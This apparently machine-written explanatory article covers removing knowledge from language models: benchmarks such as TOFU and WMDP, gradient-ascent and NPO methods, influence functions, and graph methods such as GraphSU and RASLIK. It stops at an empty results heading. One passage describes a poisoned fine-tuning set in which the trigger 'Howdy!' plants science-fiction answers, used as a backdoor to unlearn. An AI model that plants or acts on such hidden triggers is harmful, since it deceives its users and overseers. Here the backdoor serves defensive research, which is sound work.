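# Graphs of training-data influence for removing knowledge from language models

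## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a language model, and what could a graph add?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on chosen data, without retraining it from the start. People want to apply it to language models because these models can reproduce private details and passages of copyrighted books, and some hold technical knowledge that would help with weapons or cyberattacks. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also give people a right to erasure. A database operator can easily delete a record because it is stored in a known place, but Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* that what a language model learns from one sentence is spread across billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

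A graph could link training examples that repeat or imply one another, which would give a developer some idea of how much of the data a deletion request affects. It could also link examples to the model weights that seem to encode them. The field is young, and most systems build only part of such a graph.

### The standard of success

The forget set is the training examples named in a deletion request. The retain set is the training data whose effect on the model should stay, usually everything else. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. By the usual standard, unlearning succeeds when the changed model behaves like that reference.

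Retraining meets the standard by construction, but a developer would have to repeat a huge training run for every batch of requests. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors rarely have access to the training data they would need to retrain a model for comparison. A developer who plans ahead can reduce the amount of retraining by splitting the data into parts, saving copies of the model during training, and restarting from a copy that was not trained on the forget set, but these steps cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained.

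Experimenters avoid the problem by inventing the knowledge to be removed. For the benchmark TOFU, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 make up 200 authors, with twenty question-and-answer pairs for each, and fine-tuned models on them (gave them a short further round of training). The task is then to remove the model's knowledge of 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors and keep the rest. Since the base model was never trained on these invented authors, producing the retrained reference requires only fine-tuning the base model again on the authors who remain.

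To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues take each question about a forgotten author and calculate how probable some wrong answers are under each model, relative to a reworded correct one. They then test whether the two models' ratios have the same distribution, and call the resulting p-value forget quality. A value above 0.05 usually counts as a pass, which means that the test found no significant difference, though one may still exist. They separately score utility, the model's performance on everything it was meant to keep, as an average of nine measures that drops close to zero if any one of them does.

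### One birthplace, three training examples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on question-answer pairs about invented authors, as in TOFU. In example A, the question is where the novelist Agnes Tull was born, and the answer is Trieste. In example B, Tull was born in the same city as her translator, Piero Sandrin. In example C, from Sandrin's profile, his birthplace is Trieste. Someone then asks the developer to delete example A.

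After A is removed, a person can still infer the birthplace by combining B and C, and the model may be able to do the same. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the person who requested the removal wanted to remove the example or the fact. Comparison with the retrained reference does not settle this, because the reference would also have trained on B and C. A model could match it perfectly and still answer "Trieste".

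*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines the stricter of these goals. Unlearning is deep if the target fact does not follow, under a fixed set of inference rules, from the facts the model still holds. It is superficial if the model has lost the target but the remaining facts still imply it. A model that had lost every fact would meet the definition of deep unlearning, so the paper also requires the removal to be as small as possible. In the Tull case, erasing A and either B or C would be enough. B is about Tull, but C is about a man who did not request any removal, and the model should probably keep his birthplace.

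TOFU does not test whether the target can be reconstructed from related knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticises both TOFU and MUSE, another common benchmark, for this omission.

### Three gradient methods that use no graph

The standard methods all use the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the right answer. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the answer. The average loss is $L_F(\theta)$ on the forget set and $L_R(\theta)$ on the retain set. The gradient $\nabla$ of a loss gives the direction of weight change that increases the loss fastest, and the rate of that increase. Ordinary training takes small steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss.

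**Gradient ascent** takes the steps the other way on the forget set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_F(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of a step. This runs training backwards, so that "Trieste" becomes less and less likely as the answer to example A. But the loss has no upper limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed on a simple classifier that the push from an example stays about as large after the model has lost the answer as before, so the weights keep drifting, which they call catastrophic collapse. When they used ascent to forget 1 per cent of TOFU, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell steeply. On larger forget sets, too, utility collapsed and the model wrote gibberish. A developer could stop early, but the researchers found no reliable pattern in when to stop.

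**Gradient difference** adds a term for the data that should stay. The developer minimises

$$-L_F(\theta) + \lambda\,L_R(\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. Maini and colleagues give both terms equal weight and draw one random retain example for each forget example. The new term corrects an obvious fault in plain ascent, which has nothing in it to protect the rest of the model, and in their tests it did help. It was no cure. When they forgot 5 per cent of the authors with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, answers about the retained invented authors got sharply worse, answers about real authors suffered less, and general world knowledge barely moved. The closer the material was to the forget set, the more it suffered, which suggests that a random draw from the retain set may protect the wrong examples. The first term also still has no limit, and Zhang and colleagues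 saw this method collapse as well.

**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, was their answer to the collapse. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones. The loss to minimise is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

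where $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set, $\pi_0$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive setting. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient on each example equals the one from gradient ascent multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_0^{\beta}}$$

The factor $W$ starts at 1, where NPO and gradient ascent make the same update, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ is about 0.18 once the probability of "Trieste" has dropped to a tenth of its starting value. At a hundredth, $W$ is about 0.02, and example A barely changes the weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

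Zhang and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, which is far simpler than any language model, the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. Their TOFU results also favour NPO. With a retain term added, it was the only method that they tried that passed the 0.05 mark on the 10 per cent task while keeping most of the model's utility. They plotted each method at its best point in the run, which if anything favours the methods that collapse, because nobody would know when to stop without a retrained reference model.

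Passing the TOFU benchmark falls far short of meeting the general standard. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed gradient-based work up to mid-2026 and found no family of methods that makes a model equivalent to a retrained one.

### Which examples, and which weights

All three formulas fix how hard to push and leave two other choices to the developer. Let $\omega_i$ be the strength with which a method pushes training example $i$ towards forgetting. Let $\Delta$ be the change that the chosen loss would make to the weights, and $m$ a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each weight. The new weights are then

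$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + m \odot \Delta$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the old weights and $\odot$ for multiplication item by item. In their standard form, gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO set $\omega_i$ to 1 for everything in the forget set and 0 for everything outside it, and they set every entry of $m$ to 1.

For Agnes Tull, this means that unlearning targets A at full strength but does not target B or C. Gradient difference can make the problem worse. B and C are in the retain set, so the second term may reinforce the two facts from which her birthplace can be inferred.

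Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, argue that research has concentrated on the loss and neglected which examples to apply it to. If the developer acts on too few examples, the target stays recoverable from paraphrases and related facts, while acting on too many destroys knowledge that the model should keep. The choice of which weights to edit has had more attention. In their survey, Qiu, Tan and colleagues treat this choice as independent of the choice of loss, so a developer can combine any rule for selecting weights with any of the formulas above. Developers edit only some of the weights in the hope that a smaller edit takes less computation and does less damage elsewhere.

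There is direct evidence that links between examples affect the result of unlearning. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, noticed that the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark are almost all isolated from one another. They built a benchmark, PISTOL, from synthetic contracts between companies and people with random names. The contracts link the companies and people in a network whose shape the experimenter controls.

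In one test, Qiu, Shen and colleagues compared the removal of two contracts. One was between two well-connected companies, which had signed eight and seven contracts. The other was between the first of those companies and one that had signed nothing else. They scored each attempt by its distance from perfect forgetting with perfect retention, so lower is better. On Llama 2, gradient difference scored 65.6 for the well-connected contract and 29.4 for the other, while NPO scored 39.8 and 37.8. Across five methods and three models, the well-connected contract was harder to remove in fourteen of fifteen comparisons. The test used only one pair of contracts, but they report that denser networks were also harder in a second dataset with randomly drawn contracts.

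### Three kinds of edge

A graph consists of nodes and of edges, the weighted links between them. For unlearning, a node can be a training example or a component, meaning a part of the model that a developer can change separately, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron or a group of weights. That leaves room for three kinds of edge:

- **Example to example.** These edges make up a data graph. In the Tull case one would join A to B, since both are about Tull, and another would join B to C, since both mention Sandrin. The weight of an edge can come from shared names, from similar wording, or from an estimate of influence, the effect of one training example on the model's loss on another (influence functions are one way to make that estimate without retraining). Such edges bear on $\omega$, the choice of examples.
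- **Example to component.** An edge of this kind joins A to the neurons or weights that respond most to it. The gradient offers a cheap version, because the weights with the largest gradient on A's loss are the ones that ascent would move furthest. These edges bear on $m$, the choice of weights.
- **Component to component.** These edges follow the signal from one part of the model to the next as it produces the word "Trieste". The parts and connections that a model uses for a given behaviour form a circuit. Tracing one also bears on $m$, since it can expose a neuron that Sandrin's birthplace needs as much as Tull's.

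A complete graph would let a developer go from A to its neighbours B and C, and from there to the weights that all three share. Published systems usually build only some of these edges, and a good result for one design is not evidence that the others work. The graph of Khan and colleagues links training examples to one another but contains no model components. Prenkaj and colleagues describe two methods that work on the model side. WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to unlearning and updates only the most influential ones. CLUE traces the circuits that the forget set uses and fine-tunes only the neurons specific to that set.

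"Graph unlearning" usually means deleting nodes, edges or features from the data used to train a graph neural network (a model that takes a graph as input), as in *GIF* by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023). That is a different problem from removing knowledge from a language model.

### Benchmarks with real knowledge

TOFU and PISTOL both use invented facts. Two other benchmarks test knowledge that models learned in their original training. Retraining a model without that knowledge for comparison is too expensive, so researchers have to judge whether the removal worked from the edited model's behaviour alone.

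WMDP, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, computer security and chemistry, chosen to test knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge without revealing the most sensitive material. A successful removal method lowers the model's score on these questions, ideally to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, without changing its scores on general tests.

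The RWKU benchmark, by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), targets knowledge about 200 famous people. It provides no forget set or retain set, partly because one remembered fact may come from many training examples that nobody could track down. Its questions include adversarial prompts designed to draw out the forgotten facts, and more than 11,000 probes of neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep.

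## How can training-data influence be written as a graph?

A developer can weight the edges of a data graph by influence, but measuring influence directly would take a separate training run for each example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate influence from a single trained model. The estimate is a product of gradients, and under some assumptions a developer can divide it among the parts of the model.

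### From a removed example to an edge

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, derive the estimate by gradually fading one example out of the training data. Let $\ell_k(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $k$, and let $J(\theta)$ be the average of these losses over all $n$ examples. Suppose that training ends at weights $\theta^*$ where $J$ is at a minimum, so that its gradient there is zero. Now take away a fraction $s$ of example $i$, from $s = 0$ (the original data) to $s = 1$ (the example is gone). The best weights for the changed data, $\theta(s)$, satisfy

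$$\nabla J(\theta(s)) - \frac{s}{n}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta(s)) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation at $s = 0$ gives the rate at which the best weights move, $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i$. Here $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ at $\theta^*$, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If the weights keep moving at that rate until $s = 1$, their total change is also $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i$. Multiplying by the gradient of another example $j$ gives the change in its loss:

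$$\ell_j(\text{without } i) - \ell_j(\text{with } i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_j^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

This number can serve as the weight of the edge between $i$ and $j$. A positive weight means that removing $i$ would raise the loss on $j$, and a negative weight means that removing $i$ would lower it. Since $H$ is symmetric, the weight is the same in both directions.

The simplest version replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which leaves the inner product $g_i \cdot g_j$, up to scale. In unlearning, this inner product also predicts the side effects of gradient ascent. A small ascent step of size $\varepsilon$ on example $i$ moves the weights by $\varepsilon g_i$ and so changes the loss on $j$ by about $\varepsilon\, g_i \cdot g_j$. This approximation only requires a small step, so the model doesn't have to be at a minimum of the loss and the Hessian isn't needed. The inner product can therefore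 predict the immediate side effects of ascent well even if it predicts the effects of retraining poorly.

Researchers often divide the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients to get their cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. This keeps a few examples with very large gradients from dominating the graph.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation requires a true minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. It also uses the effect of a tiny change in the data to estimate the effect of removing a whole example, which is why *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the method as a local analysis.

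*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that large networks usually violate the first condition. The loss of these networks is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others, and developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling. The standard fixes adjust $H$ so that it has a usable inverse, but the result estimates something other than the effect of leaving an example out.

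Even the exact effect of leaving out one example is an imperfect target for influence estimates. Two training runs on the same data differ because of random initialisation and ordering, and this noise can obscure the effect. Removals also interact. If two examples both give Agnes Tull's birthplace, removing either one may change little, but removing both erases the fact. Adding the two separate estimates would underestimate the effect of removing both. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work on removing groups of examples, in which influence estimates ranked the groups well but were sometimes far off on the size of the effect.

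The size of $H$ is also a problem. For a model with $m$ weights, $H$ has $m^2$ entries and inverting it takes on the order of $m^3$ operations (*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, 2026). With 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers therefore keep a separate block of $H$ for each weight matrix and set everything outside the blocks to zero. K-FAC then approximates each block by a product of two much smaller matrices, and its refinement EK-FAC corrects the estimated amount of curvature in each direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC and a further division within each layer to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

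It is unclear how much the better approximations help in language models. Hong and colleagues tested them on small networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. A more accurate $H$ consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the error came from the part that EK-FAC corrects. But Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement from the same correction in their language models.

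### Do strong edges lead to the right examples?

An influence edge can help a developer widen a deletion request only if it leads to examples related to the target. To test whether influence methods find such examples, Sindlinger and colleagues separated out the training sentences that contained a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They trained one model with those sentences and another without them, to check that the model had learned the property from those sentences. Then they checked whether three influence methods, including plain gradient similarity, gave the sentences high scores.

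The models were GPT-2-style and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but not all of them contained the property, and the proportion that did varied with the setting.

Earlier results on facts, summarised by Sindlinger and colleagues, are less encouraging. In models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another study, the keyword-search method BM25 was better than an influence method at finding text that implied the fact. For Agnes Tull, a strong edge might lead from example A to a question about another novelist's birthplace, because the wording is alike, while no strong edge leads to Piero Sandrin's profile. Such an edge could still be a useful warning that ascent on A will disturb what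 the model knows about the other novelist, but it would be a bad reason to delete that knowledge.

### Dividing an edge among components

Suppose that a developer divides the weights into components so that every weight belongs to exactly one. Write $g_i^c$ for the part of example $i$'s gradient that falls in component $c$. An inner product is a sum over weights, so it is also a sum over components:

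$$g_i \cdot g_j = \sum_c g_i^c \cdot g_j^c$$

Each edge between two examples thus splits into links that run through layers, attention heads or single weights. When every component is a single weight, each example has an edge to each weight, labelled with one entry of the example's gradient. The link between two examples is then the sum, over all weights, of the product of their two labels for that weight. For larger components, the label has to be a list of numbers. If a developer stores only the length of $g_i^c$, the graph records how strongly an example pulls on a component but not in which direction, so two examples that pull hard in opposite directions appear closely related.

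The split survives a block-diagonal Hessian, provided that the blocks match the components. If $H_c$ is the block for component $c$, the edge becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_c (g_j^c)^{\top} H_c^{-1} g_i^c$$

With the full Hessian it becomes a double sum,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_c \sum_d (g_j^c)^{\top} (H^{-1})_{cd}\, g_i^d$$

where $(H^{-1})_{cd}$ is the part of the inverse that connects components $c$ and $d$. The terms with $c \neq d$ join the gradient of one example in one component to the gradient of the other example in a different component. They matter because retraining can make up for a change in one layer by adjusting another, and they belong to neither component alone.

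Hong and colleagues explain that the cross-component curvature is large when two components change the model's outputs in similar ways. The theoretical case for ignoring this curvature comes mostly from networks with a single hidden layer, where it becomes relatively small as the number of possible outputs grows. This would make it safer to ignore in language models, which have large vocabularies, but Hong and colleagues caution that deeper networks need further study.

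### An example with two weights

The case of Agnes Tull can show why the split matters. Imagine a model with only two weights and invented gradients. Example A, which the developer wants to forget, has gradient $(3, 4)$. Its neighbour B, which links Tull's birthplace to Sandrin's, has $(4, 3)$, and its neighbour C, which gives Sandrin's birthplace, has $(-4, 3)$. The developer takes a small ascent step of size $\varepsilon$ along A's gradient, either on both weights or on only one of them. To a first approximation the losses change as follows:

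| Weights changed | Loss on A (forget) | Loss on neighbour B | Loss on neighbour C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $+25\varepsilon$ | $+12\varepsilon + 12\varepsilon = +24\varepsilon$ | $-12\varepsilon + 12\varepsilon = 0$ |
| Second only | $+16\varepsilon$ | $+12\varepsilon$ | $+12\varepsilon$ |
| First only | $+9\varepsilon$ | $+12\varepsilon$ | $-12\varepsilon$ |

C has a strong link to A through each weight, but the two links happen to cancel. When both weights change, C is unharmed, and its total edge to A is zero. A graph that stored only totals would therefore show A and C as unrelated.

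Suppose the developer wants a smaller edit and changes only the second weight, which has the largest gradient on A. The change to the first weight had offset the second weight's effect on C, so without it the loss on C, the example the developer most wanted to keep, rises by $12\varepsilon$. B's loss rises by half as much as before, but A is also less thoroughly forgotten. To raise A's loss by the original $25\varepsilon$ using the second weight alone, the developer would need a step about 1.56 times as large. The losses on B and C would then each rise by $18.75\varepsilon$, for a total of $37.5\varepsilon$ instead of $24\varepsilon$.

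Small edits need not be harmful. Changing only the first weight would lower C's loss. But a developer can't tell which weight is safe to change from the size of A's gradient alone, because that also depends on the neighbours' gradients.

Researchers have debated a slightly different kind of cancellation in real models, where opposing gradient contributions leave a weight with little net change. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argued that this made influence scores from the last layer unreliable and recommended using the first layer. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) found little or no correlation between the amount of cancellation in a layer and how useful that layer was for choosing training data. Its experiments also showed that totals for a group of layers hide individual weights with heavy cancellation. A developer therefore has reason to examine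 the weights within layers, but cannot simply discard those where contributions cancel.

### Finding links without comparing every pair

TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs make 7,998,000 possible links, and 52,000 examples make about 1.35 billion. Each link takes an inner product between two gradients, which may each have millions or billions of entries. Khan and colleagues also use gradients for the links in their data graph. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) scores every ordered pair, which is feasible because its forget and retain sets are small.

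A search can avoid most of the pairs by starting from one unwanted output and looking only for the edges that touch it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, do this with a method called RASLIK. They assume that a developer has seen the model produce something it should not, and has no ready-made forget set or retain set. The search has four steps:

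1. RASLIK computes the gradient of every training example and compresses it into a short list of $k$ numbers, called a sketch. Each number is the inner product of the gradient with a random list of plus and minus ones. A fixed permutation sets the order of the numbers, and RASLIK scales the sketch to length one.
2. It makes a sketch of the unwanted output's gradient in the same way.
3. It takes the inner product of this sketch with each training example's sketch, which estimates the cosine similarity of the full gradients. The variance of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/k$.
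4. Examples that score above one threshold go into the forget set, and examples with strongly negative scores go into the retain set. Reversing a gradient simply reverses its sketch, so the search for opposites costs almost nothing extra.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so they computed gradients only for those matrices. With $k$ at 65,536, storage per example for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model fell from 32 megabytes to 0.25 megabytes. A query over 52,000 examples took 42 seconds, compared with 6,480 seconds with full gradients. Keyword search took 8 seconds, and comparing text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) took 6 seconds.

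RASLIK scores every training example for every query, so the saving in computation comes from the shorter lists. Liu and colleagues nevertheless call the search sublinear, meaning that its computation grows more slowly than the training data. Running one query for each of the 52,000 examples in sequence would take about 25 days, so RASLIK is practical for finding the part of the graph around one output but much less practical for drawing the whole data graph.

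The randomness in the sketches also turns the sharp cut-off into a gradual one. With an exact threshold, a slight change in the unwanted output's gradient can move examples near the cut-off in or out of the chosen sets. In one experiment, 544 examples lay within 0.01 of a threshold. Liu and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the examples near the threshold, that the gradual cut-off makes the unlearning update less variable. The guaranteed reduction in variability shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, so it is smaller for more accurate sketches.

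To test RASLIK, they fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions mixed with 5,000 poisoned ones, in which the word "Howdy!" triggered a science-fiction answer. They then chose a forget set and a retain set by various methods and applied gradient difference. For OLMo 2, a classifier estimated the probability that each answer to a triggered prompt was free of science fiction. The average was 0.91 when RASLIK chose the data, 0.87 with the true labels, 0.63 with text embeddings and 0.04 with random selection. RASLIK also kept more of the ordinary behaviour than the true labels did, with a text-overlap score of 0.56 against 0.42.

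The advantage was less clear on TOFU. With the same model and loss, overlap with reference answers on the material to be forgotten was 0.49 for RASLIK and 0.42 for the true labels (lower is better), while retention was almost equal at 0.78 and 0.76. Liu and colleagues stress that no competing method beat RASLIK on both forgetting and retention in any of their eight main comparisons. This is a weak test, because no method beat random selection on both measures in the "Howdy!" experiment on OLMo 2 either. Random selection preserved ordinary behaviour best but left the trigger almost untouched.

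RASLIK chooses a retain set of examples whose gradients point away from that of the unwanted output. Training on these examples pushes the weights in roughly the same direction as forgetting the output, which may help to explain the good results. But ascent is most likely to damage neighbours with positive scores, and RASLIK does not choose those for protection. It would also overlook neighbour C in the two-weight example, whose total score is zero, because it does not divide edges among components.

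### Tracing training data to attention heads

To learn which training examples built a particular part of the model, a researcher can keep only that part's term in the sum. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, do this for small functional units such as attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one position in the text to another. They replace the loss on example $j$ with a function $f$ that measures how well the unit does its job. The score of training example $i$ for component $c$ is

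$$-(\nabla_c f)^{\top} H_c^{-1} g_i^c$$

where $\nabla_c f$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to the component's own weights. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights against an example's gradient. A positive score means that more training on the example should strengthen the unit.

Chen and colleagues focused mainly on the induction head, which helps a model continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. To measure this, they fed the model random sequences that repeat and recorded how much the head contributed to the correct next token. The head's query and key matrices jointly determine which tokens it attends to, so they share a block of $H$ that keeps the interaction between them, rather than each of the head's four weight matrices having a separate block.

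Chen and colleagues then checked the scores by intervening in training. They trained four models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and focused on the period when the heads form. In the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 training samples for one induction head and selected the top 100,000. In one set of runs they blocked the selected samples from changing the weights, and in another they inserted extra copies. As controls, they repeated both interventions with equal numbers of random samples.

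Blocking the high-scoring samples suppressed the induction head or delayed its formation, and copying them made it form sooner. The random controls had almost no effect. The same held for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Many of the top samples for induction heads were highly repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML code. A control set matched for repeated phrases, subject area and other features had a weaker effect, so repetition alone did not explain the result.

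In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to extract patterns from the top 2,000 samples and to write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the interval in all four models:

| Model size (parameters) | Synthetic samples added | Score without | Score with | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
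| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

All four rows use patterns from the 14-million-parameter model. Patterns from the 160-million-parameter model raised that model's own score by only 2.6 per cent.

These are good reasons to believe that the edges from data to heads are causal. But deleting the most influential data for an ability may not remove it. Models with and without the high-scoring samples eventually reached similar induction scores, and the head still developed to some extent when Chen and colleagues blocked a random 95 per cent of the samples in the window. The top tenth of samples carried up to half of the total influence, but the same head could form more slowly from the rest of the training data. The result might be different for a fact that appears in only a few documents,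 which Chen and colleagues did not test. They also changed the data during training and did not try to unlearn anything from a finished model.

A training sample with an edge to one head tends to have edges to others too. Samples that scored highly for one induction head had about ten times as much effect on induction heads as on other heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened under intervention while others grew stronger, as if the function had moved between them. The method leaves out indirect effects, such as the contribution of an earlier previous-token head to an induction head.

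Tracing takes 11.6 GPU-hours for the smallest Pythia model and 384 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. For the OLMo model, Chen and colleagues only read the top-scoring samples, because testing them by retraining would have taken too much compute.

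## How does a graph widen a deletion request to related examples?

A deletion request names certain training examples (the forget set), but others may still reveal the same fact. GraphSU, a system by Khan and colleagues, links the training examples in a data graph and scores each one by its closeness to the forget set. It then pushes the model to forget the closest examples too, but less strongly. Two other systems, MAGE and Concept Unlearning, build their graphs from the model's answers, so they suit developers who no longer have the training data.

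All three graphs inform only $\omega$, the choice of which text to act on and how strongly. They do not specify which weights to change.

### How GraphSU links examples

Ideally, a developer would widen the request to example $j$ if a model trained without it could no longer reproduce the target so easily. Khan and colleagues write this as

$$M(\theta_0) - M(\theta_{-j}) \geq \epsilon$$

where $M$ measures how easily someone can recover the target from a model, $\theta_{-j}$ is the model retrained without example $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. Retraining once for every example would cost far too much. The definition also has a gap, because it takes out one example at a time and leaves the forget set in the training data. A model trained without B (Agnes Tull was born in the same city as her translator) would still have A, which gives her birthplace outright. The difference for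 B would be about zero, and B would not qualify.

GraphSU never computes this difference. It relies on similarity instead, on the assumption that similar examples support the same facts. First, GPT-4.1 reads each question-answer pair and lists its facts as triples of a subject, a relation and a value, such as (Agnes Tull, born in, Trieste). A program checks the triples, removes duplicates and merges different names for the same person. GraphSU then computes five similarities for a pair of examples, each between 0 and 1, and combines them into one edge weight:

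$$w_{ij} = \min\left(1,\; 0.7\,s^{\text{entity}} + 0.5\,s^{\text{relation}} + 0.5\,s^{\text{value}} + 1.0\,s^{\text{meaning}} + 0.7\,s^{\text{gradient}}\right)$$

The first three compare the extracted facts. Each is the number of items that both examples contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. The fourth is the cosine similarity of the two examples' text embeddings.

The fifth is a narrow form of gradient similarity. GraphSU takes the gradient with respect to the final layer's activations, just before the model turns them into next-token probabilities, rather than with respect to the model's weights. It then averages this gradient over the tokens of the answer. For one token the gradient is $U^{\top}(p - y)$, where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, $y$ has a one at the correct token and zeros elsewhere, and $U$ is the model's output matrix. The score therefore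 compares the errors in two sets of predictions, but doesn't show which earlier layers the two examples would change. GraphSU also sets negative cosines to zero, so the graph cannot record that two examples have opposing gradients.

The five coefficients add up to 3.4, but the edge weight is capped at 1, so many pairs can reach the maximum. Examples A and C both give Trieste as a birthplace, so they share a relation and a value, and those two terms alone bring their edge to 1. A question about another novelist, born in Oslo, also shares the relation with A, and a meaning score of 0.5 would bring their edge to 1 too. So the weight does not distinguish C, which helps to reveal Tull's birthplace, from an example that reveals nothing about her.

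### Spreading the request through the graph

GraphSU keeps at most 30 edges for each example and spreads the deletion request along them. The score $r_i$ of each example satisfies

$$r = (1-\rho)\,P^{\top} r + \rho\, s$$

Here $s$ divides a total of 1 equally among the seeds, which are the examples in the forget set. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from $i$ to $j$ divided by the total weight of all edges at $i$. The score $r_i$ is the long-run share of time that a random walker on the graph spends at example $i$. At each step, the walker jumps back to a seed with restart probability $\rho$, which keeps the scores tied to the request, and otherwise follows an edge, taking heavier edges more often.

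Take A as the only seed, with an edge of weight 0.8 between A and B, an edge of weight 0.2 between B and C, and $\rho = 0.5$. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the direct edge between A and C. From A the walker can only go to B. From B the walker goes back to A with probability 0.8 and on to C with probability 0.2, and from C the only way is back to B. This gives three equations:

$$r_A = 0.5 + 0.4\,r_B, \qquad r_B = 0.5\,r_A + 0.5\,r_C, \qquad r_C = 0.1\,r_B$$

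The solution is $r_A = 0.633$, $r_B = 0.333$ and $r_C = 0.033$. If restarts were less frequent, the scores would depend less on the request. As $\rho$ approaches zero, they approach each example's share of the total edge weight (0.4, 0.5 and 0.1), and B would outrank A, the example that the developer wants the model to forget.

GraphSU next selects the highest-scoring neighbours, up to a fixed number, and turns their scores into forgetting weights. Seeds get a weight of 1. A selected neighbour gets

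$$\omega_i = c\left(\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the selected neighbours, $c$ is a cap and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. With a cap of 0.35 and an exponent of 1, the forgetting weights are 1 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.035 for C. Sandrin's own record thus gets a small push, whether or not it ought to get any.

Both steps use only relative sizes, so changing the two edge weights to 0.08 and 0.02 would leave the scores and forgetting weights unchanged. The top neighbour always gets the full cap. Even if a seed has no truly related examples, the request could therefore still extend to its nearest lookalike, unless GraphSU had already pruned the edge or rejected the neighbour for a low score.

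### The loss

The loss to minimise is

$$\sum_i \left[\omega_i\,L_{\text{forget}}(i) + \lambda_r\,L_{\text{retain}}(i)\right] + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

The forgetting term has three parts. One flattens the predicted probabilities at the tokens to be forgotten, one lowers the probability of the correct tokens, and one moves the model's internal representation of those tokens away from the original. The retain term is the ordinary loss on tokens that should stay. The last term keeps other predictions close to those of the old model.

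Khan and colleagues test three kinds of request. Complete deletion targets whole answers, and entity deletion targets everything about one person, including aliases. Partial deletion targets a few words of an answer and keeps the rest, so for these requests they switch off the third part of the forgetting term. For complete deletion, training runs for 1,200 steps, and GraphSU introduces the neighbours after step 120. It adds at most 72 neighbours for complete and entity deletion. For partial deletion, it adds at most 40, with a cap of only 0.15.

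### Results against the seed-only control

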